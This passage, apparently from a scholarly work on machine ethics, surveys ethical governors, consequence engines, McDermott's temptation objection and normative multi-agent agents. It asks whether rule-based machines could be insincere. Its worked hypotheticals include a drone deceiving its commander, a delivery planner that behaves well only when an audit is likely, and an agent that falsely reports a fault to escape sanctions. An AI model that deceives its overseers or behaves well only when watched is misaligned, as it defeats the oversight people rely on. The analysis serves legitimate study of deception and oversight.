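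Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, called the concept of an ethical governor misleading and dangerous. He objected that the designer or operator of a war robot has a conflict of interest that the designer or operator of a steam engine did not. Presumably an army wants its robots to win as well as to obey the law. On this view the bad faith would be human, since an army could publicise its governor and then set the constraints so loosely that it seldom intervened. It is unclear whether any army will adopt such a governor. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know if the US Defense Department would use his architecture.

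### A guilt variable that disarms the robot

The "ethical adaptor" deals with harm that the governor failed to prevent. It maintains one number, which Arkin and colleagues call guilt, though they do not mean that the robot feels anything. After firing, the robot estimates the damage from its sensors and from reports by people on the ground, and compares this with the estimate it made beforehand. Guilt rises when the damage is significantly worse than expected or when operators criticise the robot.

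In one simulation, an unmanned helicopter bombs an enemy unit and expects no civilian harm. Two noncombatants die and a nearby building is badly damaged. Each death adds 1 to the total. The excess over the casualties that the target's importance would justify adds 50, and the excess damage to buildings adds 25. The adaptor then multiplies the total by 0.75, because the mission is of medium importance:

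0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

This exceeds the limit for the robot's most destructive weapons, so the adaptor disables its guided bombs. The robot attacks the next target with missiles, more civilians die, and guilt reaches its maximum of 100. The adaptor then disables all the weapons until an operator overrides it or people review the mission. On a high-importance mission, the multiplier would be 0.5, and the first attack would have added only 38.5 to the robot's guilt. The researchers chose the numbers arbitrarily to demonstrate the mechanism.

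Guilt cannot fall during a mission, so the robot cannot regain the use of its weapons by behaving well. This removes one possible reason to feign remorse. A planner that valued its weapons and could predict what operators would say might still hide civilian casualties from them to avoid criticism, but the adaptor does not supply the planner with any such prediction. When criticism arrives, the guilt value rises and weapons switch off, but the robot does not choose its actions to influence the operators' judgement.

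### The same laboratory's work on deception

In a project on deception with Alan Wagner, Arkin's laboratory also gave robots a model of someone else's reactions. Arkin and Wagner defined deception as a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator, and called its target the "mark". Their method comes from interdependence theory, a psychological account of how much people's outcomes depend on one another's choices.

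The robot starts from a table of payoffs for each combination of its own action and the mark's. It calculates how strongly its payoffs depend on the mark's action and how far the two parties' payoffs agree. The algorithm treats deception as warranted when dependence is above one threshold and agreement is below another. Deception may therefore be warranted when a robot is hiding from an enemy, but not between teammates who both gain from the truth.

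Suppose the robot plans to hide in the left of three corridors. The enemy gains 10 by searching the correct corridor and loses 10 by searching a wrong one, and the robot's payoffs are the reverse. The robot works out that a search of the left corridor would hurt it most. It then constructs the payoff table it would like the enemy to believe, with a lower payoff for searching on the left and higher payoffs elsewhere. It predicts how each of its possible false signals would change the enemy's beliefs, and looks for one that would produce roughly that table. It might leave muddy tracks towards the centre corridor and then hide on the left.

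This robot meets part of the definition of insincerity, since it models another party and acts to influence that party's beliefs. But it makes no moral claim by leaving the tracks, and the enemy is an opponent rather than an assessor. Arkin and his colleagues also proposed kinder uses, such as calming a panicking disaster victim or getting a patient with Alzheimer's disease to accept treatment. They acknowledged that people could misuse the techniques and called for discussion of what rules should constrain designers.

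The 2012 paper presents the governor and the deception work side by side, but none of its experiments combines them. Its closing research agenda proposes combining models of human partners with moral emotions and the governor, so that care robots would respect people's dignity. Arkin told the robotics website Robohub that his group had developed an "intervening" governor for health care, to help manage the relationship between a patient and a caregiver. Extending the governor to care settings is a different project from giving a governed robot the ability to deceive its overseers.

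Suppose an engineer installed the deception algorithm in the drone's mission system and made the human commander the mark. The governor as described would not prevent this, because false tracks are not a lethal action. The mission's payoff depends on whether the commander authorises the strike, and the two sides' payoffs conflict whenever the commander would rather spare the funeral. In those cases, the algorithm would recommend deception. If the drone then assured the commander that the strike respected the laws of war, because it predicted that saying so would win approval, it would meet all three conditions for insincerity.

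By 2012, one laboratory had described in a single paper most of the ideas needed to describe an insincere robot: a machine with a mission, a moral check on that machine, and a detailed account of when deceiving someone is advantageous. This is evidence against a strong version of the claim that symbolic machine ethics had no conceptual room for such a robot. But the researchers did not combine these ideas to describe a robot that professes moral principles to get past its overseers.

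### A robot that simulates the consequences

Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, instead gave his robots a simulator, or "consequence engine", which predicts the outcome of each action available to the robot. The method relies more on simulation and arithmetic than on logical deduction, so it is symbolic only in the broad sense that people wrote its rules and formulas and can read them.

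In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) explain the method with an example in which a robot and a person are near a hole in the ground and the person is walking towards it. The engine rates the danger of each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
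| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot keeps to actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, accepting a low-speed collision to stop her before she reaches the hole.

The researchers tested this with small wheeled robots and a virtual hole, using a second robot in place of the person. The ethical robot could simulate about 30 actions every half second, looking ten seconds ahead. It had its own destination, but in every run of the two-robot trial it left its route to intercept the other robot, then continued. With two robots to save, it rescued at least one in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%. In the run that the paper illustrates, it tried to save both and saved neither. The program had no way of settling a tie,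 so small differences in timing and starting position mostly settled it, though an onlooker might have taken the robot's failure for reluctance.

The robot's second aim here is to reach its destination. According to an article on Robohub, the consequence engine runs alongside the controller and inhibits bad actions without controlling the robot. The ordinary controller then chooses among the remaining safe actions, according to Robohub's *Ethical robots*. Outside of rescues, the robot is just driving across the room, but during a rescue there may be only one acceptable action left, which the ethics layer in effect chooses.

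Unlike Arkin's mission controller, this robot models a person. Winfield and his co-authors suggest that it has a very simple "theory of mind", the ability to represent what another agent will do. But the program represents the person only as someone who might fall into a hole. It does not represent her opinion of the robot, so she has no role in it as a judge.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, came closer to a judge. They programmed a humanoid Nao robot to follow Asimov's laws, with a second Nao acting as the human, and gave the first robot the assumption that the human prefers it to follow her orders. Obeying an order scores 1 and disobeying scores −1. As long as the human is safe enough, the desirability of an action is

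robot's safety + order score − 0.75

where safety runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the human orders the robot to a dangerous spot, where its safety would be about 0.08. Obeying scores 0.08 + 1 − 0.75 = 0.33. Staying somewhere safe scores about 1 − 1 − 0.75 = −0.75, so the robot goes. If the human is in serious danger, the program ignores both the order and the robot's safety and considers only hers. In the experiments, the robot broke off from an order to stop the human approaching a dangerous place, and then carried the order out.

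The robot therefore acts on a prediction about what the human would like. But it does not predict that a displeased human will correct it or switch it off, and obedience would score the same if she had left the room. It also has no hidden purpose that her approval would serve. Pleasing her is one of its ethical rules, which anyone can read.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, verified a model of the consequence engine using model checking, an automated search through the states a program can reach. They showed that the engine selects actions that protect humans from harm when it can. For present purposes, this is a stronger result than a proof that an action is permissible, because it concerns which action the engine selects. People still have to decide the ethical priorities beforehand.

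In a 2015 Robohub post, *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, Winfield called the robot an "ethical zombie". Its rules compel it to minimise harm, so it cannot choose how to behave, and it cannot justify its decisions afterwards. He still considered it an explicit ethical agent in Moor's scheme, since it evaluates the consequences of its actions and uses rules to choose between them. He asked how much moral ability the robot had, but not whether the same conduct could serve some other aim.

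### The shell game

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield show how easily the same machinery could serve another aim. They imagine a woman playing a shell game against a swindler. Her robot assistant, Walter, has X-ray vision and can see which cup hides the ball. An ethical Walter points to the correct cup when she is about to choose the wrong one.

In the experiment, two places on the floor of a 3 by 2.5 metre arena served as buttons and replaced the cups. One Nao played the human and started walking towards a button the experimenters had selected. The other Nao had information about which button was correct. About once a second, it predicted where the human was heading and evaluated five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button.

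The program scores each predicted outcome by how far someone ends up from the wrong button. If *d* is that distance in metres, the score is

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

This gives about 0.08 at the wrong button and more than 0.99 a metre away from it. The program calculates separate scores for the human and the robot, and a single line of code determines which one counts. The researchers ran three versions that differed only in that line.

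| Version | What the robot maximises | Human heads for the correct button | Human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | The robot does nothing. | The robot points to the correct button, and the human switches. |
| Competitive | The robot's own score | The robot goes to the correct button and blocks the human. | The robot goes to the correct button, and the human loses. |
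| Aggressive | The human's score with a minus sign | The robot points to the wrong button, and the human switches. | The robot does nothing, and the human loses. |

The paper shows three runs of each situation. These are enough to demonstrate the change in behaviour, but not how easily a robot could fool a person, because the researchers had programmed the "human" to go wherever the other robot pointed.

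Moor's list of bad machines had no counterpart to the explicit ethical agent. The aggressive robot is such a counterpart, since it represents what is good for the human, predicts how its actions will affect her, and chooses the worst outcome. It became bad because a person edited its values, not because it reasoned its way out of its principles or waited for an opportunity.

The robot that points to the wrong button does deceive the player. The same gesture helps her in one version and harms her in another, and she can't tell which by looking. In that respect the robot's aim differs from the one its conduct suggests, so it arguably meets the first condition for insincerity. But the program doesn't represent her as someone who assesses the robot, and the robot points to make her walk to the wrong button, not to seem moral. It misleads her about the button, and it doesn't try to look good when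 that would interfere with its goal. The competitive robot doesn't lie, since it walks openly to the correct button and gets in her way.

The aggressive robot could become insincere if it predicted further ahead. Suppose the player bets 1 euro on a first game and 10 on a second, and the robot simulates both games to minimise her total winnings. If it gives her bad advice, she stops trusting it and guesses in the second game, where she breaks even on average. Misleading her at once therefore leaves her 1 euro down overall. If the robot helps her first, she wins 1 euro, keeps trusting it and then loses 10, a net loss of 9. The robot would therefore give good advice in the first game. It would be acting as an honest assistant because of the effect on a person who was judging its advice, and it would meet all three conditions.

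Vanderelst and Winfield's robot cannot do this, because it simulates only the current trial and assumes that the human will follow its advice. But the method does not rule it out. The robot would need a longer simulation and a rule for how trust responds to experience, and a programmer could write both in readable code. An inspector who read that code on the first day, while the advice was still good, could still find the minus sign.

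### What Vanderelst and Winfield concluded

In the abstract of a 2016 preprint with the same title, Vanderelst and Winfield still advocated ethical robots, but warned that engineering alone could not prevent misuse and would need the support of legislation. In the 2018 version, however, they concluded that even strong governance leaves serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into real safety-critical robots, such as driverless cars. In another Robohub post, *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but that he was no longer sure.

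Vanderelst and Winfield name three risks of ethical robots. A manufacturer might build in unethical behaviour to exploit customers, a user or technician might choose bad settings, and hackers might change the rules, perhaps in a whole fleet of cars. They consider hacking the most serious. Encryption and requiring a robot to authenticate its rules with a secure server would help, but neither would stop the most determined attackers. Ordinary robots are vulnerable too, but Vanderelst and Winfield argue that an ethical robot is easier to turn into a weapon because a few rules control its behaviour.

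The experiment supports part of this argument by showing that once a robot can predict what will hurt people, reversing its purpose takes very little work. But leaving out the ethics layer might not remove the danger, since a robot that drives or works among people may need to predict their movements anyway, and an attacker could use those predictions.

All three risks begin with a person who changes or misuses the robot's values. In discussing dishonest manufacturers, however, Vanderelst and Winfield mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015. Volkswagen's engine software detected when a car was undergoing an official emissions test and reduced its emissions properly only then. The software was not a moral agent, and the motive for the deception was the company's, but conventional code with explicit rules was enough to make a machine comply with a standard only when it was being tested.

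## McDermott's objection that a machine without temptation makes no ethical decisions

EthEl never has to choose between a patient's welfare and something it would rather have. Drew McDermott considered that kind of choice the central case in ethics and doubted that a program could make ethical decisions without facing it. He argued this in "Why Ethics Is a High Hurdle for AI", a 2008 conference paper, and again in "What Matters to a Machine?" (2011), a chapter in Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson's edited volume on machine ethics.

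### Knowing what is right and wanting something else

McDermott opens the chapter by asking what "moral machines" are supposed to contrast with, and suggests amoral or immoral ones. He complains that machine ethicists say little about what would make a machine ethical or unethical. Some of them, he writes, simulate how altruism might evolve. Others try to prove that a program will not do something unethical, such as violate someone's privacy, or implement theories of ethical reasoning, sometimes to build advisers. He counts Moor's work and the Andersons' 2006 special issue as research on ethical reasoning.

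McDermott's own thesis is that ethical behaviour is extremely difficult to automate, partly because it requires "solving all of AI". To handle a patient's refusal of treatment without help, for example, a program would have to recognise fear, depression and religious conviction. MedEthEx avoided that problem because a health-care worker supplied the facts. McDermott adds that even solving all of AI might not be enough.

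The remaining difficulty is temptation. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in their *Introduction* to the part of the book that contains McDermott's chapter, explain that his paradigm of an ethical dilemma is a person who knows the morally correct action but has a reason to do something else, either selfish or for the sake of someone they care about. For example, a surgeon may know that she should report her own mistake, but the report could end her career. Her husband would face the same kind of dilemma if he saw the mistake.

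McDermott attributed such dilemmas, and our regrets about our decisions, to the "idiosyncratic architecture of the human brain". According to Anderson and Anderson, he thought this was virtually impossible to automate, and so thought it extremely unlikely that anyone could create a machine complex enough to act morally or immorally.

A program may therefore reason about ethics without making an ethical decision. St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018), in *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, summarise this as the difference between understanding a dilemma and being conflicted by it. They recount McDermott's example of a completely autonomous robot that makes an informed choice between options with moral implications but does not care about those implications in the ordinary human sense. For the robot to make an ethical decision, something would have to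 matter to it. More facts or better logic would not help, because it already understands the choice.

### What a planning program would need

Giving a program a temptation is harder than it looks. Suppose a pharmacy uses a planner to route its delivery van. One plan takes an inhaler to an asthma patient first and completes 8 deliveries that day. A faster route completes 11 but leaves the inhaler until last. An ethics component subtracts 5 points from any plan that keeps an urgent patient waiting, so the faster route scores 6 against the other's 8, and the planner picks the plan that delivers the inhaler first.

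The planner only compares two totals, 8 and 6, so the 11 deliveries do not tempt it. If a programmer reduced the penalty to 2, the fast route would score 9 and the planner would choose it. This would not be giving in to temptation either, since the planner would have no other measure of which plan was right. The badly chosen penalty would have made its ethics wrong, or at least different from ours.

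To get closer to McDermott's paradigm, the programmer could keep the moral verdict separate from the choice. The ethics component would record that the inhaler should go first, and the planner would follow this verdict unless the fast route gained more than 4 deliveries. On a busy day when the fast route gained 6, the program would list one plan as right and carry out the other, roughly as a weak-willed person does.

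McDermott would presumably still object. The extra deliveries benefit the pharmacy, while the program gets nothing from them, so it has no self-interest for the verdict to conflict with. It also doesn't mind having left a patient short of breath. A programmer could add a variable called "regret" that rose after each lapse, much as Arkin's adaptor has a variable called guilt, but the same objection would apply. It is unclear whether any added machinery would satisfy someone who thinks that caring must be like human caring. If none would, the objection is about consciousness or biology, and the temptation example adds little support for it.

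Arkin's drone also falls short of making an ethical decision, but in a different way. Its mission controller proposes to bomb the funeral and its governor forbids it, so the drone contains a conflict. But the controller does not know that the strike is wrong, and the governor has no desire to carry it out. A tempted person both knows that an act is wrong and wants to do it, and has to decide whether to go ahead.

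### Moor's angels

Moor asks why robots could not be "more like angels than we are". This is a natural reply to McDermott's objection, although Moor was writing about free will and did not mention McDermott. To support this suggestion, Moor compares an ethical robot to a chess program, which can play at championship level without free will because it makes the moves it needs to make.

The chess comparison works if an ethical decision, like a chess move, is equally good whoever makes it and for whatever reason. McDermott claims that it is not. Kant's two shopkeepers behaved the same way but differed in moral worth. Moor has given a good reason to expect correct decisions from a robot without temptations, but he hasn't shown that they would be ethical decisions in McDermott's sense.

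Kant's own treatment of angelic wills helps Moor more. *Kant's Concept of the Holy Will* explains that the human will is in constant tension, under obligations and imperatives, while a holy will agrees with the moral law by its nature and needs no coercion. Kant thought the holy will was better than ours, not a defective moral agent, so a Kantian cannot say that goodness always requires a struggle. Unlike ours, a holy will is not subject to the word "ought", because it could not do otherwise.

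So Moor's robots might be good without having any duties. That would be an odd result for him, since his phrase about acting "from ethics" echoes Kant on acting from duty. This conclusion also assumes that a machine's rules can be its will in the relevant sense, but a cash machine pays out the right money by its nature, and nobody would say it has a holy will.

Sanwoolu (2025) avoids this difficulty in *Kantian deontology for AI* by arguing that AI systems differ in kind from the moral agents Kant had in mind, but that people can still align them with his ethics. Moor could take the same position, conceding McDermott's point about agency but denying that it matters to anyone building a robot.

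### The Andersons' answer

In their introduction, Anderson and Anderson object to McDermott's definition. They predict critics will say that few ethicists would accept it, because an ethical dilemma typically involves being unsure which of several possible actions is correct, rather than knowing the correct action and not wanting to do it.

They are right about the usual meaning of "dilemma". The medical cases behind EthEl are dilemmas in this sense, since a doctor with nothing to gain could be unsure whether to accept a patient's refusal. If she thinks hard and decides to accept it, it would be strange to say that she hasn't made an ethical decision because nothing tempted her. Her case is a good counterexample to the view that every ethical decision requires a temptation.

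McDermott could still reply that the doctor is the kind of being who can be tempted, even if she is not tempted today, and that MedEthEx is not. He could also give up the word "dilemma" and keep the claim that nothing matters to the program. The Andersons' definition does not answer that claim. They define a dilemma as involving uncertainty, and MedEthEx is never unsure, because it subtracts the scores and applies four clauses, so the dilemma it resolves is the doctor's.

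When the Andersons endorsed Dietrich's view that selfishness is a product of human evolution, they in effect agreed with McDermott that machines need not have our temptations. They saw the absence of temptation as an advantage, while McDermott saw it as a reason to deny that the machines were moral agents.

Colin Allen, the philosopher who helped devise the comparative moral Turing test, said in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* (2010), an interview that does not mention McDermott, that some ethical theorists treat the conflict between selfish inclination and duty as the central problem of moral agency. He added that this "assumes a form of psychology that may not apply to artificial agents".

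This is the most promising reply, because McDermott's own explanation supports it. If our dilemmas come from an idiosyncrasy of the human brain, he needs an argument that they are essential to ethics and not just to human ethics. McDermott might answer that a being with no such conflicts would not need ethics. That seems too strong, since two perfectly unselfish doctors with two patients and only one dose would still have to decide who gets it.

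Allen also said that he worried less about whether machines "really" make decisions than about whether they could weigh the factors important for ethical ones. He pointed out that machines were already approving credit card transactions and allocating hospital resources, and that most of those making harmful decisions could not take the harm into account. McDermott's objection has no bearing on this practical question, since a patient who gets the right treatment benefits whether or not the machine had to overcome temptation.

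### Whether anyone should build a machine that can be tempted

If McDermott is right about what ethical decisions require, anyone who wants a genuine artificial moral agent must want one that could do wrong. Anthony Beavers accepts this in *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?*. He argues that, for Kant, the moral law appears as an "ought" only to an agent that might break it, so engineers would have to build robots that could act immorally. Beavers concludes that we cannot morally want such robots and should want ones that only simulate moral behaviour. He then asks why we should want anything different for human beings, and takes the awkwardness of that question as evidence against Kant.

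Beavers's robot simulates a moral agent roughly in the sense that it does what one would do, without pretending to be one, so the word "simulate" could mislead here. The robot does the right thing without being able to do otherwise, and a machine with no other aim has nothing to conceal.

The philosopher Ryan Tonkens had set machine ethicists a related puzzle in 2009. White's *Autonomous Reboot* describes it as the challenge of finding a framework in which artificial agents are rational and free, as Kant requires, but also perfectly ethical, not just reliable. Freedom seems to include the freedom to do wrong, which a perfect machine would lack.

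Many engineers would willingly give up a machine's freedom to do wrong. Dennis and Slavkovik's 2018 survey, *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, begins with Mark Twain's remark that man's ability to do wrong makes him morally inferior to any creature that cannot. They describe the goal as a system that knows right from wrong and is unable to do wrong. They would consider such a system a success, even though McDermott would say it lacks something a moral agent needs.

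A few symbolic researchers did model temptation. In *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues (2014) start from akrasia, the Greek term for acting against one's own better judgement. Their human example is Jones, who knows he ought not to drink until he passes out and earnestly wants not to, but does so anyway in cheerful company. In the robot version, as Dennis and Slavkovik describe it, a robot guarding a prisoner of war has one module for self-defence and another for managing detainees. When someone attacks it, it must choose whether to retaliate with violence. Bringsjord's group concluded that the underlying architecture must be capable of ethical reasoning so that it can predict and prevent such conflicts.

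This counts against the idea that symbolic methods can't represent a conflict between duty and another motive. It counts less against McDermott, who could say the guard robot only has two modules with incompatible outputs and doesn't care about either. Unlike the pharmacy planner, the robot also has a plausible interest of its own in surviving. The researchers treated the conflict as a fault to prevent, and nobody in the example is pretending.

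### Temptation is not insincerity

Jones is tempted but not insincere, because he earnestly wants to stay sober. Temptation is a second motive that competes openly with duty, so duty must also be a real motive for the agent. An insincere agent has a motive that makes use of the appearance of duty. A hypocrite who avoids drink in front of his employer may feel no conflict at all, since staying sober there serves his ambition.

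The distinction is less clear if weakness of will is impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, the moral philosopher R. M. Hare held, as Socrates had, that nobody can do one thing while holding, in the fullest sense, that he ought to do another. On that view, Jones did not fully hold that he ought to stop drinking, so he was mistaken or half-hearted about his own values. But he was still not insincere, as the term is used here, unless he professed the principle for its effect on someone who was judging him.

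The pharmacy planner can illustrate both motives. The tempted version records the right plan but abandons it when the fast route gains more than 4 deliveries. An insincere version would tell anyone who asked that urgent patients come first, but would aim only to maximize deliveries. It would estimate the chance that the pharmacist will check the log, because if she finds that the inhaler went last, she will suspend the program and it will lose 10 deliveries. It would therefore take the fast route only when the gain is more than 10 times the chance of a check.

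| Day | Gain from the fast route | Chance of a check | Tempted program | Insincere program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 50% | Inhaler first | Inhaler first |
| Pharmacist on leave | 3 | 10% | Inhaler first | Inhaler last |
| Busy | 6 | 50% | Inhaler last | Inhaler last |
| Busy, with an audit expected | 6 | 90% | Inhaler last | Inhaler first |

The tempted program and the insincere one behave identically on the ordinary day and the busy day, so an examiner who changed only the size of the gain might conclude that both were sincere but weak. Changing the chance of a check distinguishes them, because the insincere program behaves better than the tempted one on the day of the audit. This result is uncomfortable for anyone who judges machines by how they behave under inspection.

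The insincere program is also simpler than a tempted one in one respect. It needs only a single aim, a prediction about the pharmacist and a sentence to print, with no regret and no moral verdict that conflicts with its aim. McDermott's reasons for thinking that nobody will build a tempted machine are therefore no reason to rule out an insincere one, even if he was right that a machine cannot care about anything.

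McDermott noticed that such machines had no motive that could conflict with their principles, and he treated this as a gap in their moral agency. His stated thesis is about how difficult ethical behaviour is to automate. Machines too simple to act morally or immorally also seem incapable of hypocrisy as a moral failing. But the three conditions for insincerity do not require a moral agent, and the pharmacist would have been wrong to trust the program whether or not anyone could blame it. The amoral and immoral machines that McDermott uses as contrasts at the start of the chapter do not naturally suggest a machine that only seems moral either.

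St Amant and colleagues extend the argument with an example that comes closer to the question of insincerity. They imagine a man called John who understands right and wrong but cannot care about anything. They would worry about him even if he had been a model citizen, and they think it natural to ask whether he really cares or is "only pretending".

But that question introduces a motive, which the original description of John excludes. A man who cared about nothing would have no reason to pretend. If John is pretending, he wants something, perhaps to be left alone or to be trusted with other people's money, and what he wants is more alarming than his lack of feeling. Likewise, a robot with programmed empathy is pretending only if the display serves some aim of its own. Otherwise, any pretence belongs to the people who designed it.

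Allen had touched on this danger in his 2010 interview, eight years before the army report, while discussing robots that display emotions. He warned that if a robot looks sad when a person is sad, the person may assume the robot has more empathy than it has. He still thought robots should detect people's emotional responses, because anger or sadness is evidence that an action was wrong. But he did not want them to "do whatever it takes to get a positive emotional response". A robot that did so while professing concern for the people it pleased would be insincere. Allen mentioned this only as a limit on how robots should use emotional feedback, and did not connect it with the selfish inclinations he had said might not apply to robots.

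## Symbolic agents that could break norms and lie

While machine ethicists were trying to build programs that always followed their moral rules, other AI researchers, working on multi-agent systems, were designing programs that could decide to disobey. In a multi-agent system, many programs, often with different owners, share an environment such as an online market. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) defines its field as the area where research on these systems meets the study of norms. A norm here is any rule about what agents ought to do, such as a speed limit or a moral principle.

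These researchers relied on logic and explicit rules as much as the machine ethicists did. Their agents, and some programs that other symbolic researchers designed to lie, are the strongest evidence that a program made of readable rules could be insincere.

### Why an agent should be able to break a norm

Most software cannot break the rules it is programmed to follow. In 1999 Cristiano Castelfranchi, Frank Dignum, Catholijn Jonker and Jan Treur proposed "deliberative normative agents", which represent norms explicitly and reason about whether to follow them. They argued that intelligent violations can be useful. For example, a hospital robot that has to keep to the right of a corridor should cross to the left when a stretcher needs to pass. Unlike EthEl's clauses, which determine what the system does, norms in this design only influence which goals and plans the agent adopts.

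The idea is still central to the field. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues hold that a norm-aware agent needs, among other things, to be able to violate a norm knowingly and with an understanding of the consequences.

In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) discuss the objection that computer programs already model ideal behaviour and should no more break rules than crash. They reply, following Dignum, that an autonomous agent may want to do something else more than it cares about the obligation. Norms also conflict with one another. If an agent ought to be both honest and polite, and the honest answer is rude, it has to violate one of the two norms.

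### A selfish agent and a social agent

BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each of these is a component containing if-then rules, which the agent uses to build a set of conclusions. A rule applies only if its "if" part is already in the set and its "then" part contradicts nothing there. So when two rules conflict, the agent applies the one it tries first. It tries rules in an order set by a ranking of the components, and after each successful step it goes back to its beliefs to work out what else follows.

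Four components can be ranked in 24 ways, but Broersen and colleagues consider only the six that put beliefs first. An agent that put desires before beliefs would engage in wishful thinking. It might conclude that it was going on a long holiday because it wanted one, even though it knew it could not get time off work.

One example is a person who wants to smoke in an office where smoking is forbidden. The table compares two agents in this situation that have the same rules and no earlier intentions about smoking. The "social" agent puts obligations before desires, and the "selfish" agent does the reverse.

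| Step | Social agent | Selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Belief: this office is a non-smoking area. | Belief: this office is a non-smoking area. |
| 2 | Obligation: in a non-smoking area, do not smoke. The rule applies. | Desire: smoke. The rule applies. |
| 3 | Desire: smoke. This contradicts step 2, so the rule does not apply. | Obligation: in a non-smoking area, do not smoke. This contradicts step 2, so the rule does not apply. |
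| Result | It does not smoke. | It smokes. |

The selfish agent correctly believes that the office is a non-smoking area, and its program includes the rule against smoking. Broersen and colleagues implemented a prototype in Prolog, a logic programming language, so an inspector could follow every step. A motive that competes with duty is therefore easy to write in symbolic form, and researchers were doing so several years before the 2005 symposium.

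But the selfish agent is not insincere, because it doesn't claim to hold any principle and would smoke in front of the building manager. Broersen and colleagues point out that other agents matter to their agent only to the extent that its norms and commitments represent them, so nothing in the program represents anyone who might judge it.

They do discuss one case in which somebody's opinion matters, taken from an earlier paper by Dignum and three co-authors. Al owes one task to Bob and another to Chris, and he cannot do both. He also has a duty to tell Bob if he won't do his task. Even if the task is trivial, Bob will see Al as unreliable if Al drops it without telling him. Al can take this into account only if he works out the consequences of each choice before committing to one. The full version of BOID therefore constructs several complete sets of conclusions and then selects one.

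If Al does Bob's task only to protect his reputation, he resembles Kant's shopkeeper who gives correct change to attract customers. If he also tells Bob that he came because a promise is a promise, he is insincere. Broersen and colleagues list ways an agent might select among the sets, such as choosing at random or preferring sets that satisfy more desires, but leave the question for further research. A programmer could add a rule that selects whichever set makes the agent look best.

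### Predicting what the enforcer will do

Guido Boella, a computer scientist at the University of Turin, and Leendert van der Torre, one of BOID's designers, made the enforcer of the norms an explicit part of the agent's reasoning. Their *Fulfilling or violating obligations in normative multiagent systems* (2004) classifies the reasons an agent might fulfil or violate an obligation. It begins with an agent that has only motivations, then adds abilities, beliefs and finally actions for observing its surroundings.

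Boella and van der Torre (2005), in *Normative Multiagent Systems and Trust Dynamics*, formalise an agent that attributes goals and desires to the normative system. These attributed goals and desires become the agent's obligations. Since the agent can reason about how the system will behave, it can violate a norm when it believes no sanction will follow.

An agent can arrive at such a belief in several ways. To punish a violation, an enforcer has to notice it, treat it as a violation, and be willing and able to impose a penalty. Suppose a file-sharing network requires members to upload as much as they download, and one member's agent wants to save bandwidth. The example is invented, but Boella and van der Torre describe this kind of reasoning, except for the false statement added in the last row.

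| What the agent believes about the enforcer | What it predicts if it does not upload | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| It logs all traffic and suspends freeloaders. | Suspension | Uploads |
| Its log is out of service today. | The enforcer will not notice. | Does not upload |
| It wants to keep its members more than it wants to punish them. | The enforcer will notice and do nothing. | Does not upload |
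| It accepts reports of technical faults without checking them. | The enforcer will excuse it if it reports a fault. | Does not upload, and reports a fault that never happened |

In the first three rows, the agent clearly has a representation of a judge, and it uploads only because of what it predicts the judge will do. It would also fail the inspector test for the shop robot, because it stops uploading as soon as it learns the log is out of service.

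It is less clear that the agent professes a principle it does not act on, because that depends partly on how other people interpret its conduct. Designers introduce sanctions because they expect some agents to be self-interested. If everyone on the network knows that members upload to avoid suspension, the agent is merely prudent, like a driver who slows down for a speed camera without pretending to care about the speed limit. But suppose the network awards a "trusted member" badge for a good record of uploading, and people take the badge as a sign of commitment to sharing. Then the same uploads give a false impression of the agent's motive, and the agent meets all three conditions for insincerity.

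The last row does not depend on this. By reporting a fault, the agent presents itself as a member that was willing but unable to comply, when it did not want to. It meets all three conditions, and the rules it would need are no more unusual than those in BOID.

Boella and van der Torre suggested that their theory could help people decide when to revise their trust in an agent. Castelfranchi (2013) went further in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, arguing that norms require certain mental attitudes as well as behaviour, and opposing their reduction to sanctions and incentives. On that view, an agent that uploads only because it fears suspension does not fully satisfy the norm.

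### A sincerity condition in a technical standard

The false fault report would break a rule of the best-known standard for messages between agents. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, published a communication language so that programs from different makers could work together. The standard defines each type of message by the mental states that should accompany it. If agent *i* sends agent *j* an "inform" message with content *p*, *i* must believe *p* and must not believe that *j* already has a view on whether *p* is true. The purpose of the message is to make *j* believe *p*.

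The requirement that *i* believe *p* is a sincerity condition. The philosopher John Searle used this term in the 1960s for the state of mind that a speech act expresses, such as the belief behind an assertion or the intention behind a promise. By the late 1990s engineers were writing sincerity into a standard for symbolic agents, which they would hardly have done if no one could conceive of an insincere one.

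However, an agent can satisfy FIPA's condition by believing everything it says and still mislead its listeners about why it acts. If the shop robot believes that giving correct change is fair, it can say so without violating the condition, even if it gives correct change only to protect the shop's licence. It would violate the condition if it said that it gave correct change *because* doing so was fair.

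Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, criticised definitions of this kind in "Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles" (1998). A standard is useful only if someone can check whether a product conforms to it. An outsider can see the messages an agent sends but not the beliefs behind them, and a sincere agent and a lying one may send the same message. So nobody can verify from outside that an agent meets the sincerity condition. The source code might help, but competing companies have good reasons to keep theirs private. Even with the code, an inspector would have to decide which parts of the program count as beliefs.

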